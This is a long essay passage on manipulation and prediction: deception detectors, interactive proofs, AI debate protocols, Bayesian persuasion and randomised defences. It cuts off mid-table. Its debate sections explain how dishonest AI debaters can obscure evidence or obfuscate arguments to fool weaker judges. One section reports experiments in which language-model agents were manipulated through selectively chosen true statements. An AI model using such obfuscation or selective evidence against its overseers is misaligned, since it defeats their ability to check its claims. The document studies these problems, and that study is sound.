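Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the detector works. In the ultimatum game, the deceiver still poses as a random sender, but it varies its offers so that they don't compress too well and includes enough generous ones to keep the receiver's total within the normal range. When it can no longer profit while staying within that range, it makes a low offer and sets off the alarm. With both settings at 0.3, the sender with the lower threshold did this after six rounds.

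The detector doesn't expose the deceiver, and even gives it a reason to learn a better disguise. But it makes the disguise expensive, because the deceiver has to pay roughly what a random sender would. A deceiver that imitated a random sender perfectly would escape detection, but the receiver would then get what it expected.

This protection fails if the deceiver can do all its damage in one move, because a victim that compares totals over many rounds will notice only afterwards. Alon and colleagues give the example of the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, who is kind to the children until she is ready to eat them. The agents in Xu's argument about the universal prior similarly predict honestly until an important decision comes up.

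False alarms are a bigger problem in practice. With ω at 0.1, an honest random sender has about a one-in-five chance of falling outside the range at any given check, because the range covers only the middle 80% of cases, and one failure is enough to rule it out. In the simulations, the loosest settings wrongly stopped somewhat fewer than half of the games with honest random senders, and the strictest stopped nearly all of them. Even at the loosest settings, the receiver's average earnings from such senders fell from 0.5 a round to about 0.4.

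Suppose one sender in ten is a deceiver, every deceiver eventually sets off the alarm, and 40% of honest senders also set it off. The probability that an alarm has caught a deceiver is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 22%. Refusing all further offers is a harsh response to an alarm that is wrong nearly four times out of five. Alon and colleagues suggest that the detector could instead report how badly the known explanations fit, so that the receiver can respond in proportion.

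The alarm also can't distinguish deception from other surprises. A partner can set it off by making mistakes or by being more generous than the receiver expected. Deeper reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes simulations in which deeper agents saw through bluffs but also read intentions into random or harmless behaviour, and harmed themselves as a result, in a way that resembled paranoia.

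### Checking a claim with secret coin tosses

The detector needs to observe many rounds of behaviour. If an agent hears only one claim from someone who knows far more, it has to test the claim directly.

Computer scientists study this with a weak verifier and a prover that can compute anything. Their standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. Showing that they aren't is harder, because there may be too many relabellings to check (20 points allow about 2.4 × 10^18) and nobody has shown that a short written proof always exists.

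The lecture notes *IP = PSPACE* describe a way for the verifier to find out by questioning the prover:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels on that graph and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the shuffled copy came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A cheating prover gets through 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

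The verifier can test the prover without comparing the graphs because it knows how the coin landed and the prover doesn't. However intelligent the prover is, it can't work out the toss from the shuffled copy. If it could predict the toss, it would pass every round. According to the course notes *Computational Complexity*, a verifier that uses no randomness gains nothing from asking questions. The prover could predict the whole conversation and write it down in advance as a proof for the verifier to read.

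An interactive proof lets a verifier with limited time accept true statements with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, whatever a dishonest prover does. Repeating the test reduces both kinds of error. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that the problems that can be checked this way are exactly those in PSPACE, a result *Lecture 07* calls remarkable. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. It includes working out who can force a win in many board games. *Permanent and Interactive Proofs* explains why no problem outside PSPACE can be checked this way. A computer could find the prover's most convincing strategy by trying every possible conversation, which takes a very long time but little memory.

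This is a strong guarantee for the weaker party, but it covers only statements with an exact mathematical definition. The homeowner in XOR blackmail couldn't use it to check her house for termites, and a buyer couldn't use it to find out whether a contract is fair. The honest prover may also need far more computing power than any real prover has.

### Debate between strong reasoners

Many claims depend at some point on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a program. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed handling such claims through debate, in which two strong AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which has won.

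*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. A second AI says that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing its calculation step by step. The second then disputes one step, saying that a library used there doesn't behave as the first AI claims. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look this up without understanding the rest of the program.

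Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets a limited judge settle every problem in PSPACE if both debaters can compute anything and play perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that work in this field generally assumes that questions have a structure that lets someone certify the answer. Debate would not help with a question that nobody could break into checkable parts.

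Giving an adviser an opponent seems to help the judge. In experiments reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes came from advisers obscuring relevant evidence that a second debater could have pointed out.

The quality of the judge matters too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate made people more accurate, especially those who had been unsure, but had mixed effects on weaker language models, making some less accurate. A judge also cannot count on the truth being more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more easily of true positions than of false ones only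 when the people were confident to begin with and the AI talked with them rather than giving bare hints.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues that compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. For the same gap in ability, debate did best, but all four methods worked less often as the stronger system improved.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

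In theory, debate can also fail because a debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime. But Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody has a fast method for that. If he guesses an interval, Alice divides it into ten more. If only one path leads to the error, he has a one in a million chance of following it through six levels.

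A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones, and an honest opponent who knows the argument is wrong can't show where the error is. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a claim a human can judge.

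Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten intervals contains a factor, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each of her statements a 90% chance of being true. For simplicity, suppose the judge can check whichever statement Alice picks. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, averaging zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high. She can't profit from the obfuscation because Bob's 90% matches the uncertainty they share.

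This creates a risk for honest provers, because Bob could defeat a sound argument by slightly doubting every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 99 of its steps to be right, ρ is 99, because a 1-in-99 chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

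They prove that an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it can earn a guaranteed average reward whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable. An unstable argument therefore fails even when it is true, so the method errs on the side of caution. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version came out in July 2026.

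The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on which strategy Alice has chosen. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, because its method for constructing one requires already knowing the right answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but their bound on it grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

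Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove some of these limits. In their version, Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise the debate moves to a subclaim he picks at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. Then she has falsely counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob picks one at random from the papers she counts as support, he has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching her, even if he has no idea which papers she is lying about. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single lie could create that majority and he would catch it only one time in 50,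 so he objects and she loses.

If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 4^3, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false claim by Alice. If they hold the debate 300 times, he has about a 99% chance of catching her at least once. With 99 subclaims at every step, checking everything would mean asking a human 970,299 questions. The guaranteed minimum of 1 in 64 applies to each question, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's.

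Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions. The methods behind Shamir's theorem avoid this barrier by using the details of the computation they check. To use them here, someone would need to read the code of human judgement, which Li and colleagues think implausible. A weaker reasoner therefore still can't check long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, unless they are mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

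The harder condition for an agent that faces a manipulator alone is that someone of similar ability must want to expose the manipulator. Li and colleagues mention work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) that needs only one prover but requires the whole computation to be laid out in advance. Debate also relies on the judge's answers to the final questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems, along with debaters who hide information in their subclaims.

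### True evidence, chosen to persuade

The termite blackmailer's letter was true, so the homeowner would have gained nothing by checking it. The letter worked because of the rule the blackmailer used to decide who received one.

Language models are easy to mislead with selected truths. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models read true statements about six news events. The researchers chose and ordered the statements to suggest rumours that the statements didn't establish. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, a model read that a police officer was present at the start of an attack and later read that he had died, and it concluded that he was the first victim.

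Models still accepted the rumour more than half the time when five copies took a majority vote or another model reviewed the decision. Their agreement added no evidence because they had all seen the same selection of statements. Checking whether any single statement directly supported the rumour made the models' decisions 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate.

The models mistook a link they had guessed for one they had been told. A manipulator can also benefit from a listener who makes no mistakes. Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 paper *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a hypothetical prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can choose any investigation, but the judge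 knows how it works and he must report the result honestly.

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that always implicates the guilty and implicates an innocent person with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, she then convicts 60, and 30 of them are innocent.

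| | Implicated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

Anyone implicated is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent but not which half. (If she acquitted in a tie, the prosecutor could implicate 29 innocent people instead of 30 and get 59 convictions.)

The prosecutor manipulates the judge, because he uses a model of her to choose the evidence, but he doesn't deceive her by Alon and colleagues' standard, because she never believes anything false. He gives her just enough information to change her verdicts, but it doesn't make them more accurate. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she ignored him and acquitted everyone.

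The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50% and acquits everyone else. Honest evidence can't change the average probability across all defendants, which stays at 30%. If she instead sentenced each defendant in proportion to their probability of guilt, the average sentence would be the same whatever he investigated. But because she treats 50% the same as 100%, he investigates in a way that leaves the defendants she will convict at exactly 50% and everyone else at 0%.

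She would do better if she could commit to a stricter standard. If she refused to convict anyone less than 90% likely to be guilty, he could get at most 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33%, of defendants convicted, and she would be right in nearly 97 cases out of 100. But this standard would be hard to keep, because if he ignored it and brought her someone 60% likely to be guilty, convicting would be the better choice in that case.

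The judge would also benefit if the prosecutor had an opponent. Suppose a defence lawyer could order one more test on the 60 people implicated, and it showed for certain that one of them was guilty. Only 29 of the other 59 would be guilty, just under half, so the judge would acquit all 59. A prosecutor who expected this would have to bring stronger evidence.

The scheme also depends on the prosecutor knowing the judge's preferences precisely. Robertson shows this for a judge who especially dislikes convicting innocent people. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 to her, acquitting a guilty person 0, and convicting an innocent one −2. She then convicts only if guilt is at least 75% likely. A prosecutor who knows this can still get 40% of defendants convicted, but one who thinks her standard is 50% presents the evidence described above, and she acquits everyone.

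In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty, although the judge does. If the true share is 20% and he plans for 30%, his investigation implicates 20 guilty people and about 34 innocent ones out of every 100 defendants. Each implicated person is then only about 37% likely to be guilty, and the prosecutor gets no convictions.

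## Secrecy, randomness and other ways to resist prediction

The prosecutor who was wrong about how many defendants were guilty won no convictions. An agent can try to keep its predictor as badly informed by hiding how it decides, ignoring what the predictor shows it, or choosing at random. It can also defeat one kind of forecast without doing any of these things.

### Doing the opposite of a forecast

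A box with a red light and a green light can be wired so that when someone types in a forecast of which light will flash next, it flashes the other one. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls this a counterpredictive device. It is easy to build and uses no randomness, yet nobody can type in a correct forecast. A faster computer or a better model of the box won't help, because the forecast itself helps determine which light flashes.

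The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that people can be unpredictable in this way even if physics is deterministic. This seems to conflict with Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the state of every particle could foresee everything. Ismael replies that only the complete state of the universe fixes the future, and nothing inside the universe can know the complete state. To be certain what will happen here in one second, a predictor would have to know what is happening now up to 300,000 kilometres away, before light from those events could reach it. But a superior predictor doesn't need certainty, so this limit does little to protect its target.

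The device can prevent a forecast from being correct only if it receives the forecast before it acts. If one person types "red", a second person watching can write "green" in a notebook and be right every time. Newcomb's predictor, the seller of the boxes and Odd in matching pennies all keep their forecasts secret, so an agent that would contradict any forecast it saw is no threat to them.

Contrary agents are also easy to steer. Anyone who wants the green light can get it by typing the false forecast "red", while privately and correctly predicting green.

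Scriven also considered an agent that works out the forecast for itself, by simulating the predictor, and then does the opposite. Computing power does matter in this case. Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, uses the same idea. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior, then ran forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stopped if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

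### Making a decision unprovable

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir Nesov, 2012) turns Turing's argument into a defence called the diagonal step. The agent simulates the predictor and, if the simulation predicts an action, takes a different one. A predictor that announces only what it can prove will then have nothing to announce. The agent must know how the predictor works and be able to run the simulation to the end, so the diagonal step mostly protects strong agents from weaker predictors.

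Nesov also uses it to stop an agent from predicting itself. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem chooses by looking for proofs of what each act would pay. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent is going to take both boxes, "if I take one box, I get nothing" is true. If the agent found a proof of this statement first, it would take both boxes, which would make the statement true.

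To prevent this, the agent first checks whether its own proof system can prove that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action, which makes the proven statement false. A system that proves only true statements therefore can't contain such a proof, and the agent never has to carry out this rule. But because the agent would carry it out, the system can't prove what the agent will do.

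A real agent can't search every proof, so it needs to know how far to look. Suppose the ordinary proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 has length L, and a misleading proof of at most the same length shows that one-boxing pays nothing. The agent can't receive both amounts, so the two proofs combine into a proof, a little over 2L long, that it won't take one box. If the agent checks all proofs up to that length before deciding, it will find this one and take one box, which makes the conclusion false. A sound system can't prove a false conclusion, so the misleading proof can't exist.

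The agent can still prove conditional statements such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000", and Nesov thinks agents that want to cooperate need to be predictable in this way. Nesov suggests a similar trick for a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is simpler than the player. The player resolves to take both boxes if it ever works out, early in its reasoning, that the predictor expects it to take one. This keeps the player from learning the prediction too soon, and may keep its reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow. Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and Nesov replied that the post didn't offer a complete decision procedure.

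The decision is unprovable only for a particular proof system searching for a limited time. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent until the copy decides will still learn the agent's decision.

### Withholding information and refusing input

An agent can try to make it harder for a stronger predictor to exploit it at any of the three steps in *Diagonalization*: building a model of the agent, drawing predictions from that model, and finding inputs that manipulate the agent.

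An agent can make itself harder to predict by keeping its code private and limiting its contact with possible adversaries. An adversary who has only records of the agent's ordinary behaviour may not be able to tell how it would respond to a new kind of offer.

In an earlier essay, *Paranoia*, Habryka discusses the more drastic method of removing suspected adversaries. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal civil servants. Some spies were real. Messages the American government released in 1995 showed that Julius Rosenberg, whom it had executed in 1953, belonged to a Soviet spy ring. But spying is hard to prove, and Habryka thinks such purges also hurt innocent people and make everyone more suspicious and less responsive to evidence. Secrecy can do harm too, since a driver who can't tell whether a stranded hitchhiker would pay may leave them by the road.

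The defence against the third step is to refuse input. American courts keep a lot of relevant evidence from juries because a skilled lawyer could use it to mislead them. A manipulator with fewer channels to an agent has to search harder for an input that works.

This defence is dangerous if the manipulator controls the channels that remain. Official figures, for example, are meant to stop interested parties from pushing their own numbers, but during the Vietnam War the official count of enemy fighters came from the military, which was an interested party. The CIA analyst Samuel Adams found evidence of about 600,000 fighters, far more than the official estimate. The CIA's director made his staff accept the military's numbers, and a conference settled on 299,000.

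An agent can sometimes use suspicious information for some conclusions and ignore it for others, as Nesov suggests in a comment on *Diagonalization*. For example, the homeowner in XOR blackmail could use the letter to learn what the predictor expects of her, but ignore it when deciding whether to pay.

Outside help may be more useful than any of these defences. A person buying a used car can pay an inspector, though *Paranoia* describes a hypothetical salesman who also owns the inspection business and the firm that certifies inspectors. Habryka admits that the three-step model includes only the agent and its adversary, leaving out independent auditors and other allies.

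### Erratic behaviour and small repertoires

An agent can hinder the second step, drawing predictions, by behaving erratically. If it always reacts to a message in the same way, the predictor can learn the reaction by running its model once. If it reacts the way the predictor wants 60% of the time, the predictor needs roughly a hundred runs to distinguish that from 50%, and it may have thousands of messages to test.

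Habryka's example is Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war". As a reader pointed out in a comment on *Diagonalization*, this was mostly a threat to retaliate, and its randomness mattered less.

According to the same comment, erratic behaviour backfires against a predictor that can foresee it. The agent thinks its action is surprising, but the predictor chose its message to produce that action. Habryka agreed with this objection.

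The reader recommends that an agent in this position do as few different things as possible, by doing nothing where it can and otherwise following an established procedure. Hackers look for rare states in which a computer system misbehaves, and con artists try to get employees to break protocol, so an agent that never does anything unusual gives a manipulator less to exploit.

In a simple model, a predictor that can trigger any of an agent's possible actions can do more harm when the agent has more of them. Suppose the value of each action to the agent is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. If the predictor triggers the worst of n actions, the agent gets 1/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.25 with three possible actions but only about 0.01 with a hundred.

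A small repertoire is safe only if the agent can tolerate the result of every action in it, even when the predictor chooses the timing. A customer who always refuses closed boxes loses nothing to the seller, but one who always buys box 1 loses every time. An agent that sticks to a procedure will also turn down good offers that the procedure wasn't designed to handle.

### Tossing a hidden coin

Someone with a perfect model of an agent could predict its erratic behaviour, but not the outcome of a fair coin flip. Suppose that in matching pennies Even chooses by a deterministic rule, and Odd predicts each choice correctly with probability p. Odd wins a penny when the prediction is right and loses one when it is wrong, so Even loses an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 pennies per round. That is 0.2 pennies at 60% accuracy and 0.8 at 90%.

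If Even chooses by tossing a fair coin that Odd can't see, Even's average loss is zero. If Odd can predict a deterministic player's choices 60% of the time, that player loses about 20 pennies over 100 rounds, while a coin tosser usually finishes within 20 pennies of breaking even. Even doesn't have to know how Odd makes its predictions, or whether it can make any.

The protection shrinks if the coin isn't fully hidden. If Odd sees the result in one round out of ten, it wins all of those and breaks even in the rest, so Even loses an average of 0.1 pennies per round. Randomising also forgoes winnings against a weak opponent. If Odd showed tails 60% of the time, Even could win an average of 0.2 pennies per round by always showing tails, but would only break even by tossing a coin.

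Tossing the coin costs Even nothing. The cost may be higher elsewhere, as it is if a seller punishes buyers for randomising.

### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced this problem in 1978. A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death has already predicted which city the traveller will be in, Damascus or Aleppo, and will wait there whatever the traveller does. Its predictions are never wrong. In the *Cheating Death in Damascus* version, the traveller values survival at $1,000, and going to Aleppo costs $1.

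Causal decision theory (CDT) gives the traveller no stable answer. A traveller who is 90% sure of staying thinks Death is 90% likely to be in Damascus, so staying seems worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as the traveller leans towards fleeing, Death seems more likely to be in Aleppo, and staying looks better. The two options balance when the traveller is 50.05% sure of staying. On one account of CDT, the traveller then decides by a mental coin flip. Death can foresee the result, so the traveller always dies, and about half the time has also paid $1 to go to Aleppo.

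Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant who sells a coin that even Death can't predict. Suppose the coin costs $1 and going to Aleppo is now free. A traveller who buys the coin and uses it to choose a city has a 50% chance of survival, while one who doesn't buy it is certain to die.

A CDT follower still won't buy it. If they think Death is in Damascus with probability x, then fleeing is worth $1,000 × x and staying $1,000 × (1 − x). These add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more, while using the coin is worth $499 whatever x is. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) buy the coin, because they expect Death to have foreseen any choice they make without it. If Death were right only 90% of the time, they would pay up to $400, since the coin would raise their chance of survival from 10% to 50%.

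Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT by comparing two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that makes the direction of the kick random but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper reads the kicker's muscles during the run-up, the kicker should use the gadget. But if the goalkeeper predicts the direction when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would leave a scar without helping the kicker. Lu says Death is like the second goalkeeper, because its prediction is already in its appointment book.

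This revives the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Against the second goalkeeper, about 50 out of 100 kickers who use the gadget will score, compared with one out of 100 who don't. Lu would answer that each kicker, once on the pitch, has the same chance of scoring without the gadget. As in Newcomb's problem, the disagreement disappears if the commitment comes before the prediction. A CDT follower would then pay for the merchant's coin too.

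Lu also asks how Death could predict the traveller's decision but not the coin. Past statistics may be of little use in such a strange situation. A simulation could reproduce the traveller's reasoning until the options balanced, but Lu doubts it could show which option they would then pick, because the pick looks random even to the traveller. Lu's doubt might be right for a person but, as with the buyer of the boxes, not for a program that the predictor can run.

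In a 2017 blog post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz separates the cases by what Death can foresee. The table gives the average results at the prices above.

| What Death can foresee | CDT follower | EDT follower |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the merchant's coin nor how indecision ends | $500 | $499 |
| Only the merchant's coin | $500 | $0 |
| Only how indecision ends | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

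CDT followers do better in two of the four cases, because they don't need to pay for a coin if their own indecision is unpredictable. EDT followers do better only in the third, the one Ahmed has in mind.

Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision there. Travellers who know that Death foresees how their indecision will end know that it leads to certain death, so any definite choice looks better. But a traveller who is sure of using the coin would rather go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. No choice is stable, so CDT may have nothing to recommend. Schwarz doesn't find it obvious that randomising is right. If using the coin meant losing both arms instead of $1, someone sure of using it would think that going straight to Aleppo offered the same chance of survival and let them keep their arms. Still, Schwarz says that if decision theory needs a further rule for such cases, deciding to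 randomise is the best of the unstable options.

Travellers with no coin may still be able to reduce their losses. In a variant from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, they can pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods. Dying there is worth $500 overall, while surviving there is worth −$1. A CDT follower refuses to climb, because wherever Death is waiting, at least one of the cities would be better than the mountain. FDT and EDT followers climb, expecting Death to be there, and get $500 instead of nothing.

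### Forecasting against an adversary

A predictor can prevent someone from forming accurate beliefs, even if accuracy is all they want. In *The Unexpected Clanging*, a toy monkey sits in one of two boxes, and a player estimates the probability p that it is in the first. An AI called Omega has already predicted the player's final estimate by simulating them. It puts the monkey in the first box with probability p/2, unless p is 0, when it always uses the first box. Even though the player knows all this, any estimate they settle on will be wrong.

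Without the rule for p = 0, an estimate of 0 would be correct. More generally, if Omega's rule had no sudden jumps, at least one estimate would be correct once Omega had responded to it. Even with the jump, Omega does little harm, since a player who says 0.001 is wrong by only 0.0005. A player could also choose the final estimate by flipping a hidden coin, so that Omega couldn't foresee the number and halve it.

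A harsher adversary can make every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points, however clever the forecaster is. Suppose the adversary controls the weather and hears each day's forecast first. If the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain or less, the adversary makes it rain. Otherwise, it keeps the day dry. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) use this example in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, and it goes back to 1985 papers by Oakes and Dawid. An adversary that can predict the forecaster perfectly doesn't need to hear the forecast.

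The forecaster wants to be calibrated, meaning that it rains on 70% of the days when they say 70%, and likewise for every other number they use. Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic method can guarantee this. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomized one can, even against an adversary that knows the method and remembers all past forecasts. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true". They circulated it in 1991 and published it in 1998.

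Hart's own proof uses von Neumann's theorem about zero-sum games. If the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, including any randomness in it, they could work out each day's chance of rain, announce it and be calibrated. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the adversary might use, and the theorem implies that a single mixed strategy works against all of them. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to reduce the expected error to 1/N, so reaching an error of 10 percentage points takes at most 1,000 days, and reaching one point takes at most a million.

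This proof doesn't give the strategy itself, but Foster later found a method that is easy to follow. Suppose the forecaster uses only 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, and it has rained on too many of the days when they said 45% and too few of the days when they said 55%. For the next forecast, they choose between these two numbers at random. Rain improves the record if they say 55% and worsens it if they say 45%, and a dry day does the reverse. The adversary has to choose the weather without knowing which forecast will come up, so it can't make the record worse every time.

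As Gupta and Ramdas stress, the adversary may know the odds, but the guarantee fails if it sees the draw. They offer an alternative that needs no secrecy. The forecaster says "between 45% and 55%", and the scorer counts this as 55% if it rains and 45% if it doesn't, so the record improves either way. With ten possible forecasts, the average error after 1,000 days is at most about 6 points, whatever the adversary does. The drawback is more lenient scoring, though they argue that an interval is almost as useful to ordinary listeners as a single number.

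These theorems should make people careful about trusting forecasters with good calibration records. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) points out that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can imitate an expert's calibration. If it rains every second day, someone who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, but a listener would learn far more from someone who knew which days would be wet. A manipulator could build a well-calibrated record in the same way before giving the advice that matters.

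### Coins that a predictor can't foresee

All of this depends on a source of randomness the predictor can't foresee. A tossed coin follows the laws of mechanics, so someone who measured the toss precisely enough could in principle work out the result. Quantum measurements are safer, if current physics is right. As a comment on *The Unexpected Clanging* explains, nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so a simulation of an agent can't reproduce the results of its future quantum measurements. The predictor can still use the simulation to learn how likely the agent is to make each choice.

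Engineers design digital computers to suppress this kind of noise, and most programs that need random numbers use a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who has the seed and the program can reproduce the whole sequence. A predictor that copies an agent while the seed is in the agent's memory can therefore reproduce all the agent's future "random" choices.

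Keeping the seed secret is enough only if the predictor can't work out the seed from earlier choices. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and testing a billion billion of them per second would take roughly ten trillion years. But a predictor with unlimited computing power could test them all, and there might be a faster method than testing every seed. Nobody has proved that any generator is secure against every fast method. Such a proof would settle the open question of whether all problems whose answers are easy to check are easy to solve.

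An agent that uses a pseudorandom generator relies on its predictor being unable to solve certain mathematical problems, but a superior predictor may be the first to solve them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses, which don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, had always been there.

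The commenter suggests continually feeding quantum noise into a strong random number generator on shielded hardware. Drawing the number as late as possible also helps, because the predictor then has less time to see it and react. Neither precaution helps if the predictor has supplied the device or tampered with it.

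## Decision rules with guarantees against a better modeller

An agent that randomizes secretly can guarantee itself its maximin value, but if it meets the same opponent many times, it can often do better by tracking what has worked and doing more of it. It doesn't need a model of the opponent to do this. But an opponent that knows the agent's learning rule can work out how the agent will respond to anything it does, and only some learning rules limit what the opponent can gain from this knowledge.

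### External regret and swap regret

Suppose a learner plays a game for T rounds. In round t it takes action a_t, the opponent makes move b_t, and the learner earns u(a_t, b_t). External regret is how much more the learner would have earned by using the best single action in every round, against the same moves:

external regret = max over a of Σ u(a, b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t)

Swap regret is how much the learner would have gained by replacing, throughout its past play, each action with the best substitute for that action. If π is a substitution rule, such as "play Mid wherever I played Right and leave the rest alone", then

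swap regret = max over π of Σ u(π(a_t), b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t)

Swap regret is never less than external regret, because π can replace every action with a single fixed action. A learning rule is called no-regret if its external regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does, and no-swap-regret if its swap regret per round does the same.

Multiplicative weights, a popular no-regret rule, gives each action a weight that grows with the total payoff it would have produced so far, then picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the rule's expected regret is below 0.02 per round after 10,000 rounds. This guarantee depends on the randomness, because an opponent that could foresee every choice could give the chosen action a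 payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1.

In zero-sum games, a no-regret rule is enough to protect a learner, because the learner's average payoff approaches at least its maximin value. The learner can also profit from an opponent's habits. In matching pennies, if Odd shows tails 60% of the time, a no-regret Even will approach an average gain of 0.2 pennies a round, while an Even who tosses a coin will average zero.

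### Exploiting a learner that follows the totals

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent can exploit a no-regret learner. Deng, Schneider and Sivan give the game below in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019). The opponent's payoff comes first in each cell, and 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
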